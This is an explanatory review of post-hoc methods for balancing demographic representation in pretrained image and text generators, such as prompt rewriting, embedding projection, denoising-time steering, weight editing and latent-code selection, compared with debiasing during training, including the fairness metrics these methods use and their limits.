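# Making pretrained generative models fairer without retraining, compared with debiasing during training

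## What makes a generative model unfair, and what counts as a fix without retraining?

Generative models are AI systems that learn the patterns in a very large collection of images or text, including its demographic patterns, and then produce new images or text of the same kind. An image model given the prompt "a photo of a doctor" a hundred times might produce eighty men and twenty women. Developers can change this mix through in-training debiasing, which means training the model again, or training it further, until its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) yield a different one. Or they can correct the finished model with a post-hoc method, which might change the prompt, steer the model while it generates, or select among its outputs. Post-hoc methods matter because hardly anyone who uses a large model can retrain it. Companies offer many of the strongest models only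 through black-box access, which means users can send prompts and receive outputs through a website or programming interface but cannot see or change anything inside the model.

In the doctor example, perceived gender is the protected attribute, the characteristic across which someone wants fairness. Race or age could also be the protected attribute. An attribute classifier, which may be a second model or a person, assigns each picture to a group, and its mistakes carry over into the measured balance. The source rates are the shares the unmodified model produces, here p = (0.8, 0.2) for men and women. The target rates are the shares someone has decided the pictures should have, such as q = (0.5, 0.5) for equal numbers. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) use this notation with their own doctor prompt in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*.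 They point out that a user normally does not know p. Users can estimate it by prompting the model repeatedly and counting the results, but even a hundred pictures leave a standard error of about four percentage points.

Fairness discrepancy (FD) is the distance between the two sets of rates:

FD = √((0.8 − 0.5)² + (0.2 − 0.5)²) = √0.18 ≈ 0.42

A score of zero means the shares match the target, and a model that drew only men would score 0.71. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) defined the measure this way in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, assuming a highly accurate classifier. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) keeps the formula, with equal shares as the fixed target. Other papers calculate the score differently. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025) defines FD as the absolute difference in a group's share, which gives 0.30 for the same hundred pictures. In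 *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) sum the squared differences without taking the square root, which gives 0.18. Comparing two published scores therefore requires checking the formula behind each.

KL divergence measures the same gap in another way, as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two rates:

KL(p‖q) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

The number can be read as evidence per picture. After about twelve pictures, an observer guessing between the skewed model and a balanced one would, on average, hold odds of ten to one for the skewed model. Reversing the order of the two distributions changes the value, and KL(q‖p) is 0.22. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) rebalances the output of a finished face generator and measures imbalance by KL divergence from equal shares. Confusingly, it uses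 the name "fairness discrepancy" for a larger formula built on that divergence.

### Four meanings of fairness

FD and KL divergence both measure *balanced representation*, or how often each group appears. In *Equalized Generative Treatment*, Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) write that most work on fair generation considers only this. They object that a model can pass such a test while depicting one group badly.

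Their alternative is *equal quality across groups*. If the doctor model draws fifty varied men and fifty women who all share one face, FD is still zero. Vérine and colleagues prove that, for any overall level of error, a model can produce groups in exactly the right proportions and still concentrate the error on one group. In their simplest example, two equally large groups have errors of 0.02 and 1.98, for an average of 1.

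They also looked for the effect in real models. They discarded outputs from pretrained face generators until the gender shares matched the target, then measured precision (how much of what the model generates resembles real data) and recall (how much of the real variety the model covers). Precision differed by up to 3.2 percentage points between images of men and women, and recall by up to 7.7. For biographies written by small language models (one to four billion parameters), the gaps reached 25.4 and 15.1 points. Outputs about women usually had higher precision but lower recall, meaning that more of them resembled real data but they covered less of its variety.

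Selecting images for quality can also make a generator's outputs less balanced. In *Fairness in Generative Modeling* (Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues, 2022), a classifier labelled 4.64% of the faces from one generator as Black. That share fell to zero when a search procedure had forty tries per picture to find the one with the best predicted quality.

*Equal treatment when only the named group changes* is a separate criterion for inputs that already state or imply the group, which leaves nothing to balance. The standard test is to submit the same CV under two names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to fourteen language models. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job postings. The applicants in each pair were identical except for a name typical of Black or of White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo,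 from 2023, favoured the White-coded names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found in an earlier field experiment with large American employers. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, four showed no significant gap and nine favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points. The gender results shifted similarly, with most of the later models favouring women.

Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment, which seems right for a hiring tool. Their explanation is that developers overcorrected when they later trained these models to follow instructions and values. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and their audit includes only one model from 2023. A language model could write about male and female doctors equally often and still fail this test of equal treatment.

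The last meaning is *fairness of systems later trained on the outputs*. Organisations use generative models to produce artificial records for training other models. A common check is to train a classifier on these records and see whether it discriminates. Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, point out that financial records that yield a fair model of loan approval may still yield an unfair model of income. They would instead make the protected attribute independent of everything else in the data. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. It treats the real data as sound and calls for artificial data that reproduce them equally usefully for every group. A data set could hardly meet both standards when the real data contain strong group differences. *FairDiffuseVQVAE*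 (2026) cautions, about its own results, that a fairer classifier does not establish that the records themselves portray people fairly.

Text generated by one language model can also end up in the training data of the next. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on professional biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. They measured how unevenly the model recognised the occupations of men and women. When the model wrote each biography by continuing the opening words of a human-written one, this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while the score on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed (42.1 to 42.0). By the fifth round, the gap was 19.4 and the test score had dropped to 32.1. The pattern is less steady than the paper's summary suggests, because when the model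 wrote biographies from a few examples instead, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5 as the model became worse at recognising occupations overall.

### The target is a value choice

Even for balanced representation, q has to be chosen rather than calculated. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six language models thirty times to invent a CEO in the United States. Women made up 77% to 100% of the characters, depending on the model. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison. Women are 33.0% of current American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would be 50.0%.

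Most studies of image models aim for equal shares, which need no population statistics. But the shares depend on how someone defines the categories. With two groups, each gets half of the pictures. If one group is then split in two, its members together get two thirds, although the population hasn't changed.

Real workforce shares suit a historical reconstruction or a simulation of the labour market. They are harder to defend as a general standard because, as Zheng and colleagues argue, today's workforce partly reflects discrimination and barriers to entry, and accurate statistics about it do not show that pictures should copy it. Using workforce shares as the standard can also make a skewed model look nearly acceptable. A model that drew CEOs as 80% men would have an FD of 0.18 against the workforce and 0.42 against equal shares. Image models do not reliably match the workforce either. *Operationalizing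 Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), cites a study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of American employment figures.

A third candidate is the audience's population, so that a school in Lagos and a school in Oslo would get different generated doctors. Zheng and colleagues defend a similar target, the residents of the place named in the prompt, counted equally regardless of occupation. They distinguish these residents from the people who will see the output, who may live elsewhere. Choosing equal shares for each group instead of the resident population hardly matters for gender, but it matters a great deal for race, religion and sexual orientation. Across 51,840 generated characters, switching the target from the resident population to equal shares changed the measured distance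 from the target by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, though the characters stayed the same.

Researchers who propose correction methods mostly leave others to decide what distribution is fair. Jiang and colleagues take no position, and *FairGen* (2025) declares the question out of scope. Zameshina and colleagues aim to match the frequencies in the original training data, which would preserve any skew in that data. Nizam and Davis let the user choose equal shares, American statistics, global statistics or a custom target, and record the choice for later inspection. This is more transparent, but the same method could be used to reach a discriminatory target. Smith and colleagues found that most studies measure the distance to a target without stating how close a model must come to pass.

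### How the models produce an output

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A separate network, the text encoder, first turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. At each step, the main network uses this embedding to estimate how to make the noise a little more like a picture that fits the prompt. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses 28 steps. In systems such as Stable Diffusion, the denoising happens on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Different starting noise produces a different doctor, so a source rate of 80% means that four in five random starts produce a man. Smith and colleagues trace skew to several of these stages. The encoder may already associate "doctor" with men, and the main network can amplify the skew in its training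 images. In one study they cite, about 10% of generated engineers were women, against 25% in the training images. One can change the prompt, the embedding, the denoising steps or the weights, or choose among finished pictures.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text so far passes through layers that each compute a new set of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose that after "The doctor picked up" the model gives "his" a probability of 40% and "her" 10%. Random sampling will then produce four men for every woman among the stories that use either word. A rule that always picks the most likely token will never choose "her", so the decoding rule alone can eliminate a group that the model only underrepresents. The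 rest of the story tends to follow whichever word is chosen. A fix can change the prompt, the activations (by adding a steering vector, a direction that makes an attribute more or less likely), the token probabilities, the weights, or the choice among finished texts. Counting groups is harder than with pictures, since a text may never reveal the attribute. When Zheng and colleagues did not ask for demographic details, gender was the only attribute they could compare across all six models.

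### What "without retraining" covers

Some methods leave the model unchanged. Nizam and Davis rewrite "a doctor" into several prompts that name a skin tone or ethnic group, and Jiang and colleagues select among finished outputs. At the other extreme, Choi and colleagues train a new generator on reweighted data. Methods such as Fair Diffusion, which adds guidance inside the denoising steps, and Unified Concept Editing, which uses a formula to compute new values for some of the weights in a single step, fall in between. Fine-tuning, which further trains all the weights or a small part of them, is closer to full retraining. Shen and colleagues, for instance, train a small add-on to the weights to shift the demographic mix.

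| Type of method | Access needed | Example | Do authors call it "training-free"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and outputs only | Nizam and Davis; Jiang and colleagues | Yes |
| Frozen weights, internal access | Embeddings, activations or denoising steps | Fair Diffusion | Often |
| Frozen weights plus a small trained helper | As above, plus examples to fit the helper | Fu and colleagues; Tan and colleagues | Sometimes |
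| Weights edited by a formula | The weights themselves | Unified Concept Editing | Usage unsettled |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, training data, computing power | Shen and colleagues | No |
| Training from scratch | The full training process | Choi and colleagues | No |

Every method above fine-tuning in the table is post-hoc. Inference-time methods act during generation and leave the weights frozen. A formula edit is post-hoc but not inference-time, because it changes the weights once, before any prompt arrives.

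Usage is least consistent in the middle rows. Jiang and colleagues pair "training-free" with black-box access, meaning methods that only need to sample from the model. Fu and colleagues apply it to a method that fits a projection on prompts labelled by gender or race. Their fuller wording, training-free "with respect to the diffusion model", is accurate, but someone still has to collect the labelled prompts and fit the projection. They also describe editing embeddings as compatible with black-box access, although their system needs a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts altered embeddings, which an ordinary prompt box does not. Their literature review lists one work by Zhang and colleagues under both fine-tuning and post-hoc editing. Smith and colleagues place Unified Concept Editing under fine-tuning, even though it involves no gradual training.

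If "without retraining" meant that nothing could be trained, it would exclude even most black-box selection, which relies on an attribute classifier that somebody had to train. It is safer to describe each method by what it changes, what access it needs, and what someone must fit beforehand.

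## Can changing the prompt or its embedding balance what an image model draws?

Researchers started with the prompt because it is the easiest thing to change. They later modified the embedding, and then the weights that process it.

### Changing the words

One approach is to add an instruction to be fair to the prompt. Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, added phrases such as "irrespective of their gender" to neutral prompts. They tested three image models of the time on their benchmark, ENTIGEN, which has 246 prompts about professions, clothing and weddings. They counted men and women using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Its gender labels matched those of human annotators in 78% to 85% of cases. In the table, 0 means equal numbers of men and women in every profession,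 and 1 means that each profession had only one gender.

| Words added to "a photo of a [profession]" | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a [profession] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be a [profession]" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
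| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

"Irrespective of their gender" helped all three models, but "all genders can be" made minDALL·E more skewed. The clause about compassion, which has nothing to do with gender, helped DALL·E-mini more than either gender clause. Human annotators, who judged only images of doctors and police officers, found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion. Its score fell from 0.82 with the plain prompt to 0.68 with "irrespective of their gender" and 0.53 with the clause about honesty. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, but a user could hardly have guessed which wording would work.

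The instructions could also overcorrect. With one of them, Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers. They could also reduce image quality. The number of good pictures Stable Diffusion made per profession, apparently out of nine, fell from 8.5 to 3. Bansal and colleagues do not present such instructions as an effective remedy. A likely reason for the erratic results is that image models learn from captions, which describe pictures and seldom contain instructions. The phrase "irrespective of their gender" appeared once in the training captions that Bansal and colleagues searched.

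Naming a group in the prompt balances the pictures better than asking for fairness. Fu and colleagues tried both on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 occupations. For two genders, their fairness score is twice the rarer gender's share of the pictures. The unmodified model scored 0.167, so that share was about 8% for an average occupation. Adding an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias" raised it to 15%. Generating half the pictures from prompts that named a man and half from prompts that named a woman raised it to 37%. The same technique hardly helped with age, where the score rose only from 0.165 to 0.21.

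Dividing prompts evenly among groups requires planning a whole batch. A system that receives one request at a time can instead insert a group term at random, but this balances the shares only in the long run. Even if the model follows every prompt, about one in seven sets of twelve pictures will contain three or fewer people of one gender. Naming groups in every prompt also changes prompts that already imply a group. For instance, Fu and colleagues' evenly divided prompts produced women for "a middle ages blacksmith".

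*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lookup table of occupations known to be skewed, with instructions for each. When a prompt matches an entry, the system chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to steer the image towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse. It does this during denoising and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. Changing the probabilities changes the target balance, for instance to 70:30.

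They tested the push on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations, of which 64 had leaned female and 86 male. Afterwards, the median share of women in each group was between 46% and 54%. Some occupations stayed uneven despite these medians, such as "dishwasher", which the model often drew as the machine. Instructions to draw non-binary people gave fragile results.

Friedrich and colleagues applied the correction to every occupation in these tests, so their results do not measure how well a lookup table would identify the occupations that need it. An occupation missing from the table gets no correction. Filling in the table requires generating images for each occupation and counting the men and women in them, because the training data alone is not enough to determine the model's skew. The model's gender skew was stronger than that of its training images for 56% of occupations, about the same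 for 22% and weaker for 22%.

### Letting a language model find what the prompt leaves open

*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) replaces the table with a language model, which reads the prompt and lists the attributes that the prompt leaves unspecified and an image model is likely to fill in, along with the possible values of each. The system then picks a value at random and adds it to the prompt, so "a portrait photo of a computer programmer" might be followed by "gender: non-binary".

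They also give a formula that makes clear what all these methods are doing:

p(image | prompt) = Σₐ p(image | prompt, a) × p(a | prompt)

Here *a* runs over the values of the attribute. With the source rates of the doctor example, the model's output is a mixture of 80% pictures of male doctors and 20% pictures of female doctors. The last factor, p(a | prompt), holds those source rates. Debiasing replaces it with the target rates and leaves the other factor alone:

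p_new(image | prompt) = Σₐ p(image | prompt, a) × q(a)

Random insertion does this directly by sampling an attribute *a* from q, adding it to the prompt, and generating a picture from the result. Sakurai and Sato derive the procedure by assuming that, once the prompt is known, the picture gives no further information about the attribute. This assumption cannot literally hold, but the procedure does not need it, because choosing an attribute and then generating a picture with it already samples from the formula.

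The procedure relies on the model drawing what the longer prompt describes. If the model draws women for only 90% of prompts that say "female doctor" but men for every prompt that says "male doctor", equal target rates will yield 45% women. The procedure also preserves any difference in how the model portrays men and women.

Sakurai and Sato let q vary from workforce shares to equal shares. They raise each workforce share to the power 1/T and rescale them to add up to one. Shares of 80% men and 20% women become 67% and 33% at T = 2, and approach an even split as T grows. They used equal shares in their experiments.

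Twenty people rated sets of nine pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. For occupations, the average diversity rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92 when GPT-4o chose the attributes, and to 3.75 when DeepSeek-V3 did. Ratings for image quality barely changed, but ratings for faithfulness to the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79 with GPT-4o and 3.93 with DeepSeek-V3.

Sakurai and Sato also compared 210 pictures of CEOs with reference pictures of 54 combinations of ethnicity and gender. Without correction, 85.7% of the CEOs most resembled the reference pictures labelled "White man" or "Caucasian man". With GPT-4o, the share for these two groups fell to 24%. They report that no group exceeded 15%, but this counts "White" and "Caucasian" as separate groups.

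The weak point is the language model, which has stereotypes of its own. DeepSeek-V3 listed only "male" as a possible gender for 21 of 131 occupations and only "female" for 14. When it was used to correct prompts for nurses, the ethnicities in the pictures changed, but at least 94% of the nurses were still women, compared with at least 95% without correction. With GPT-4o, at least 45% of the nurses were men. A language model can also suggest varying attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. Given the one-word prompt "inspiration", GPT-4o proposed varying gender, race, age and profession, much like the example in its instructions, and the resulting pictures no longer conveyed inspiration. An automatic detector covers occupations that nobody thought to list, but its omissions are harder to notice than missing entries in a table.

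### Removing a direction from the embedding

Changing the embedding avoids the search for the right words. The basic technique is *projection*, which finds the direction in which "male" and "female" versions of a prompt differ and removes that component. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the text encoder gives these points:

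- "female doctor" = (1, 2)
- "male doctor" = (5, 5)
- "doctor" = (4.2, 4.4)

The difference between the male and female versions is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the gender direction is u = (0.8, 0.6). The component of "doctor" along u is 4.2 × 0.8 + 4.4 × 0.6 = 6. Subtracting six times u gives

(4.2, 4.4) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8)

This point has no component along u, since −0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. "Male doctor" and "female doctor" have components of 7 and 2 along u. Subtracting those components moves both prompts to (−0.6, 0.8) as well, so all three prompts now have the same embedding.

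*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) applies this technique to several directions at once. It then refines the projection using pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing once the attribute is removed.

The approach in the example would remove the word "female" from a request for a female doctor. Later methods therefore try to correct neutral prompts while preserving those that specify an attribute such as gender. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports doing this on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

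More fundamentally, removing the gender direction does not set the proportions of men and women in the images. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain this in *BioPro* by comparing image generation with captioning. A captioning model that has lost the gender component can write "a person", but a person drawn by an image model will normally look like a man or a woman. After projection, the gender that the model used to favour may become less likely but remain more likely than the other.

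There is also no arithmetic reason to expect projection to produce an even split. In the example, the midpoint between "female doctor" and "male doctor" has a component of 4.5, but projection moves "doctor" to 0, beyond even "female doctor" at 2. Whether the model draws mostly men, mostly women or a mixture depends on how its later layers respond to a point that no ordinary prompt produces. Lin and colleagues therefore add a calibration step that shifts some embeddings towards the underrepresented gender.

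### FairImagen

FairImagen, the method of Fu and colleagues, also combines removal with a random shift. It fits its projection to labelled prompts, such as "a lady playing computer", with a technique called FairPCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a small number of directions that preserve as much as possible of the variation among the embeddings. FairPCA adds a penalty for directions in which the groups differ:

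minimise −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

The columns of P are the directions to keep, Σ describes how the embeddings vary, and each row of B summarises the embeddings of one group. Tr(PᵀΣP) measures how much variation remains, and ‖BP‖² measures how much group information remains. A larger λ puts more weight on removing group information. Keeping fewer directions tended to make the output more balanced but less faithful to the prompt.

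The random shift comes next:

new embedding = projected embedding + ε × δ × ν

Here ν is the average embedding of one group minus the overall average, and δ is a random amount drawn from the positions of the labelled prompts along that direction. The constant ε sets the strength. Without this "empirical noise", the people in the images tended to look overly neutral. In one example, a bearded firefighter became clean-shaven.

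Fu and colleagues compared different kinds of noise, and their results suggest that the shift accounts for most of FairImagen's gain in fairness. The fairness score for gender was 0.136 with the original embedding, 0.167 with projection and random noise in no particular direction, and 0.455 with projection and empirical noise. So FairImagen succeeds mostly by putting a random amount of gender back into the embedding, which is close to a numerical version of inserting a random group term into the prompt.

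The strength of the shift also needs tuning. When Fu and colleagues varied it for pictures of firefighters, the images switched from mostly men to mostly women at a strength somewhat above zero. They attribute this to the labelled prompts, which described more men than women.

In the main test, FairImagen raised the gender score from 0.167 to 0.56, which corresponds to an average share of 28% for the rarer gender. The race score rose from 0.193 to 0.389. In the gender test, faithfulness to the prompt fell from 0.785 to 0.771 and visual quality from 0.574 to 0.541. With twelve pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced random process would have a fairness score below 1 on average. If Fu and colleagues scored each occupation separately and then averaged, choosing the gender in each picture by a fair coin flip would give a score of about 0.77.

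FairImagen had the best gender score of the embedding methods that Fu and colleagues compared. A simpler baseline that swaps gendered words scored 0.547, and FairImagen's lead over it was smaller than the variation between FairImagen runs with different random seeds. Prompts that named the group scored higher than both, at 0.732. Fu and colleagues regard those prompts as an upper bound because someone has to write them for each picture, but that reason is weaker when software can append "male" or "female" automatically.

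To balance gender and race together, they fit one projection to all six combinations, such as Asian women and Black men. In a separate test, this projection scored 0.429 for gender and 0.325 for race, compared with 0.076 and 0.136 for the unmodified model. Removing gender and then race in sequence was much worse for gender, at 0.106, and slightly better for race, at 0.345.

FairImagen still drew "the Pope" and "the King of France" as mostly male. Fu and colleagues count this as a strength because they interpret it as respecting prompts that strongly imply a gender. But a projection cannot distinguish a historical fact from a strong stereotype, and they acknowledge that it cannot fully separate bias from meaning when the two are entangled.

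### Correcting the embedding while the picture forms

Projection changes the embedding once, before the model has drawn anything. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, instead adjust it repeatedly in response to the emerging picture. They call the method Text Embedding Steering (TES). For gender, it works like this:

1. The system draws a rough preview from each random start, using only a few denoising steps. It ranks the previews with CLIP and assigns half of them the target "male" and half "female".
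2. It starts the real picture. After 5% of the denoising, it makes a few small changes to the embedding.
3. Between 10% and 50% of the denoising (steps 4 to 19 of 40), it estimates at every step what the finished picture would look like.
4. It scores that estimate with CLIP and changes the embedding in the direction that improves the score.
5. It uses the new embedding for the next denoising step. After the halfway point it leaves the embedding alone.

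The estimate of the finished picture comes from subtracting the predicted noise all at once:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε) / √ᾱₜ

Here xₜ is the current noisy picture, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and ᾱₜ is a known number that rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. In the earliest steps, the predicted final picture is too noisy to assess with CLIP. In late steps it is clear, but a new embedding can alter only details, so Kim and colleagues change the embedding only during a window of steps in between.

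The score is a loss, a number that the system tries to make small, with three parts. The attribute part is

−log [exp(s_target/τ) / (exp(s_target/τ) + exp(s_opp/τ))]

where s_target is CLIP's similarity between the estimated picture and the assigned description, such as "a female person", and s_opp is its similarity to the opposite description. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. Another part is 1 minus the similarity to the original prompt, so that a doctor continues to look like a doctor. The last part penalises large changes to the embedding.

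Kim and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. In their results for gender, lower numbers are better throughout:

| Version | Imbalance between groups | FD | Gap in prompt match between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 0.82 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| Initial update only | 0.81 | 0.40 | 5.76 |
| Repeated updates only | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1.53 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.12 | 1.44 |

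The initial update alone barely changed the imbalance, and almost all of the improvement came from the repeated corrections. Kim and colleagues conclude that a single early intervention is not enough. Their initial update is deliberately small, though, so a stronger one-off change such as FairImagen's might still be enough. The table also shows that the gap between men and women in how well their pictures matched the prompt was wider than in the unmodified model, although it varied a good deal between experiments.

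The paper's main text uses FD in its usual sense, but its supplement describes it as the distance between each corrected picture and the original. The unmodified model would score zero on that measure, so the figures only make sense under the main text's definition.

TES needs no list of occupations, because it ranks whatever the previews show. But it has to plan a batch of pictures together, and the user has to specify which groups to balance. It also depends on CLIP to recognise those groups, and CLIP is less reliable for skin colour. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, CLIP's skin colour labels matched people's in only 67% to 78% of cases.

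It is unclear whether TES still works well when the prompt is worded differently. Kim and colleagues report that the imbalance fell from 0.73 to 0.19 with a shorter prompt template. But their figures for the uncorrected model in that test are identical to those they give for a different version of Stable Diffusion, which suggests a copying error. The repeated corrections also increase the time per picture from 3 seconds to 37.

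### Rewriting the weights that read the prompt

An embedding influences the picture through the main network's cross-attention layers, which combine the text with the partly denoised image. Each of these layers has two weight matrices that convert the embedding into the numbers the layer uses. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) changes these matrices instead of the embedding.

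They start with a list E of concepts to change and a list P of concepts to preserve. For each concept in E, with embedding cᵢ, they specify the output vᵢ* that they want. The new matrix W should produce these outputs and still treat every concept cⱼ in P as the old matrix did. This means minimising

Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

Because this is a least-squares problem, it has an exact solution:

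W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

To balance "doctor", the desired output mixes in the embeddings of the groups:

v* = W_old (c_doctor + α₁ a_male + α₂ a_female)

Gandikota and colleagues find the values of α by trial and error, because the formula does not supply them. They generate pictures, count the groups with CLIP, adjust each α according to the gap between the measured and target rates, and apply the formula again. When an occupation comes within five percentage points of its target, they add it to the list of concepts to preserve so later edits do not undo the correction.

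That loop makes the method a borderline case of debiasing "without retraining". Solving the formula takes less than a minute, but the full procedure repeatedly changes the weights in response to measured errors, which is much of what training does.

Gandikota and colleagues tested Unified Concept Editing on 35 occupations, with 250 pictures of each. The average deviation from equal gender shares fell from 0.67 to 0.22, or from a split of about 84:16 to 61:39. For doctors, the split went from 89:11 to 60:40. For race, they show only sample pictures because they did not trust any classifier to count the groups. Kim and colleagues compared their own method with Unified Concept Editing and Fair Diffusion on six occupations, and found no improvement in gender balance from either of those two.

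An edit can spread to neighbouring concepts, so that making the model draw doctors as women more often does the same for teachers. The list of concepts to preserve guards against this only for the concepts it includes. *MIST* (2024) criticises such methods for needing a list of 225 professions to correct one, and instead edits only the marker that ends the prompt.

Correcting single words also leaves their combinations uncorrected. When Gandikota and colleagues generated 100 pictures of "a person", 50 showed men, compared with 88 for "successful person". The share of men also depended on the ethnic group named in the prompt, with 48 of 100 pictures showing men for "a black person" and 96 of 100 for "a native american person". A model edited to draw more Native American doctors could therefore draw more men, as could a system that inserts the words into the prompt. Balancing both gender and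 ethnicity means setting targets for their combinations and measuring the two together.

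## How is an image model steered while it generates?

Steering changes the values the network uses while it generates an image, without changing the user's prompt or the model's weights. Text Embedding Steering (TES) comes close to this because it keeps adjusting the text embedding during denoising. Other methods change the random starting point, the network's internal activations, or the partly generated image.

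### Choosing the random start

Tan and colleagues balanced the mix of faces produced by StyleGAN2, a face generator that takes no text prompt. This generative adversarial network (GAN) generates each face in a single pass from a list of random numbers called the latent code. Because the code determines the face, the mix can be controlled by choosing which codes to use.

To find out which codes lead to which group, they generated 50,000 faces and scored each with an attribute classifier. For an attribute such as "Black", they kept the codes with the top 2% and bottom 2% of scores and fitted the flat boundary that best separated the two sets. Call the direction perpendicular to this boundary n, with a length of 1. They then took three steps for each group:

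1. They moved random codes to the group's side of the boundary with z_new = z − (n·z)n + αn. The subtraction puts the code on the boundary, and the last term moves it three units to one side (α = 3) or the other (α = −3).
2. They drew a face from each of 2,500 moved codes and discarded the codes whose faces the classifier did not assign to the group.
3. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, here a combination of ten bell-shaped clouds, to the remaining codes. The mixture can supply any number of new codes for that group, and they sampled equally from every group's mixture.

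The subtraction in step 1 is the same projection that embedding methods use. But this method then moves the point to one side, so the result doesn't depend on how the network responds to a neutral point.

The table gives the imbalance as KL divergence from equal shares:

| Attribute | Training photographs | Unmodified generator | After the three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 | 0.000345 |
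| Black and gender | 0.576 | 0.608 | 0.010 |
| Black, age and gender | 0.669 | 0.726 | 0.016 |

If the logarithms are natural, 0.603 means that the classifier labelled about 1.8% of the generated faces as Black, compared with 2.5% of the training photographs. Afterwards, the share was within about 1.3 percentage points of half. "Equal shares" here means half Black and half everyone else. Few people would choose that split to represent any population, but it is useful for testing other software. Tan and colleagues ran their generated faces through two commercial gender classifiers, and both made more mistakes on women than on men (4.2% against 0.8% for Face++, and 2.5% against 0.7% for Microsoft Azure).

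Tan and colleagues also tested the method with one step removed at a time. For Black and gender together, the imbalance rose from 0.010 to 0.029 without moving the codes, to 0.040 without the filter, and to 0.027 without the mixture. They stress the importance of moving the codes, which did matter most for age and eyeglasses, but the filter mattered more for race and gender. The results therefore depend heavily on the classifier, which both filtered the codes and measured the result. They acknowledge that the classifier may be biased but assume it is good enough.

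### What the ordinary settings already do

The random noise a diffusion model starts from also seems to influence which group appears. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind TES, tested this in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated pictures of female CEOs, added heavy noise to them, and had Stable Diffusion denoise the result with the neutral prompt "A photo of a CEO". Women appeared more often than when the model started from fresh noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that the starting points leading to the rarer group lie close together, in what they call "minority regions". Another possible explanation is that the added noise left a faint trace of the original picture, which the model then completed.

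They then looked at a setting that every user of Stable Diffusion has, the guidance scale. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(with prompt) + α × [ε(with prompt) − ε(without prompt)]

If the word "CEO" makes the model more likely to depict a man, a larger α strengthens that tendency along with everything else the word implies. Kim and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures at each of five values of α for doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers. Lower values reduced the majority gender's share but also made the pictures match the prompt less well. Adding noise to the embedding in the early steps had the same two effects, for race as well as gender.

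Switching the prompt partway through generation gave more control. The model began with a prompt that named the rarer group and finished with the neutral one. The longer it used the first prompt, the larger the group's share became. This led to a milder method called weak guidance. It picks a group at random and adds that group's direction only to the positions from the end-of-text marker onwards, so the words of the prompt keep their original embeddings.

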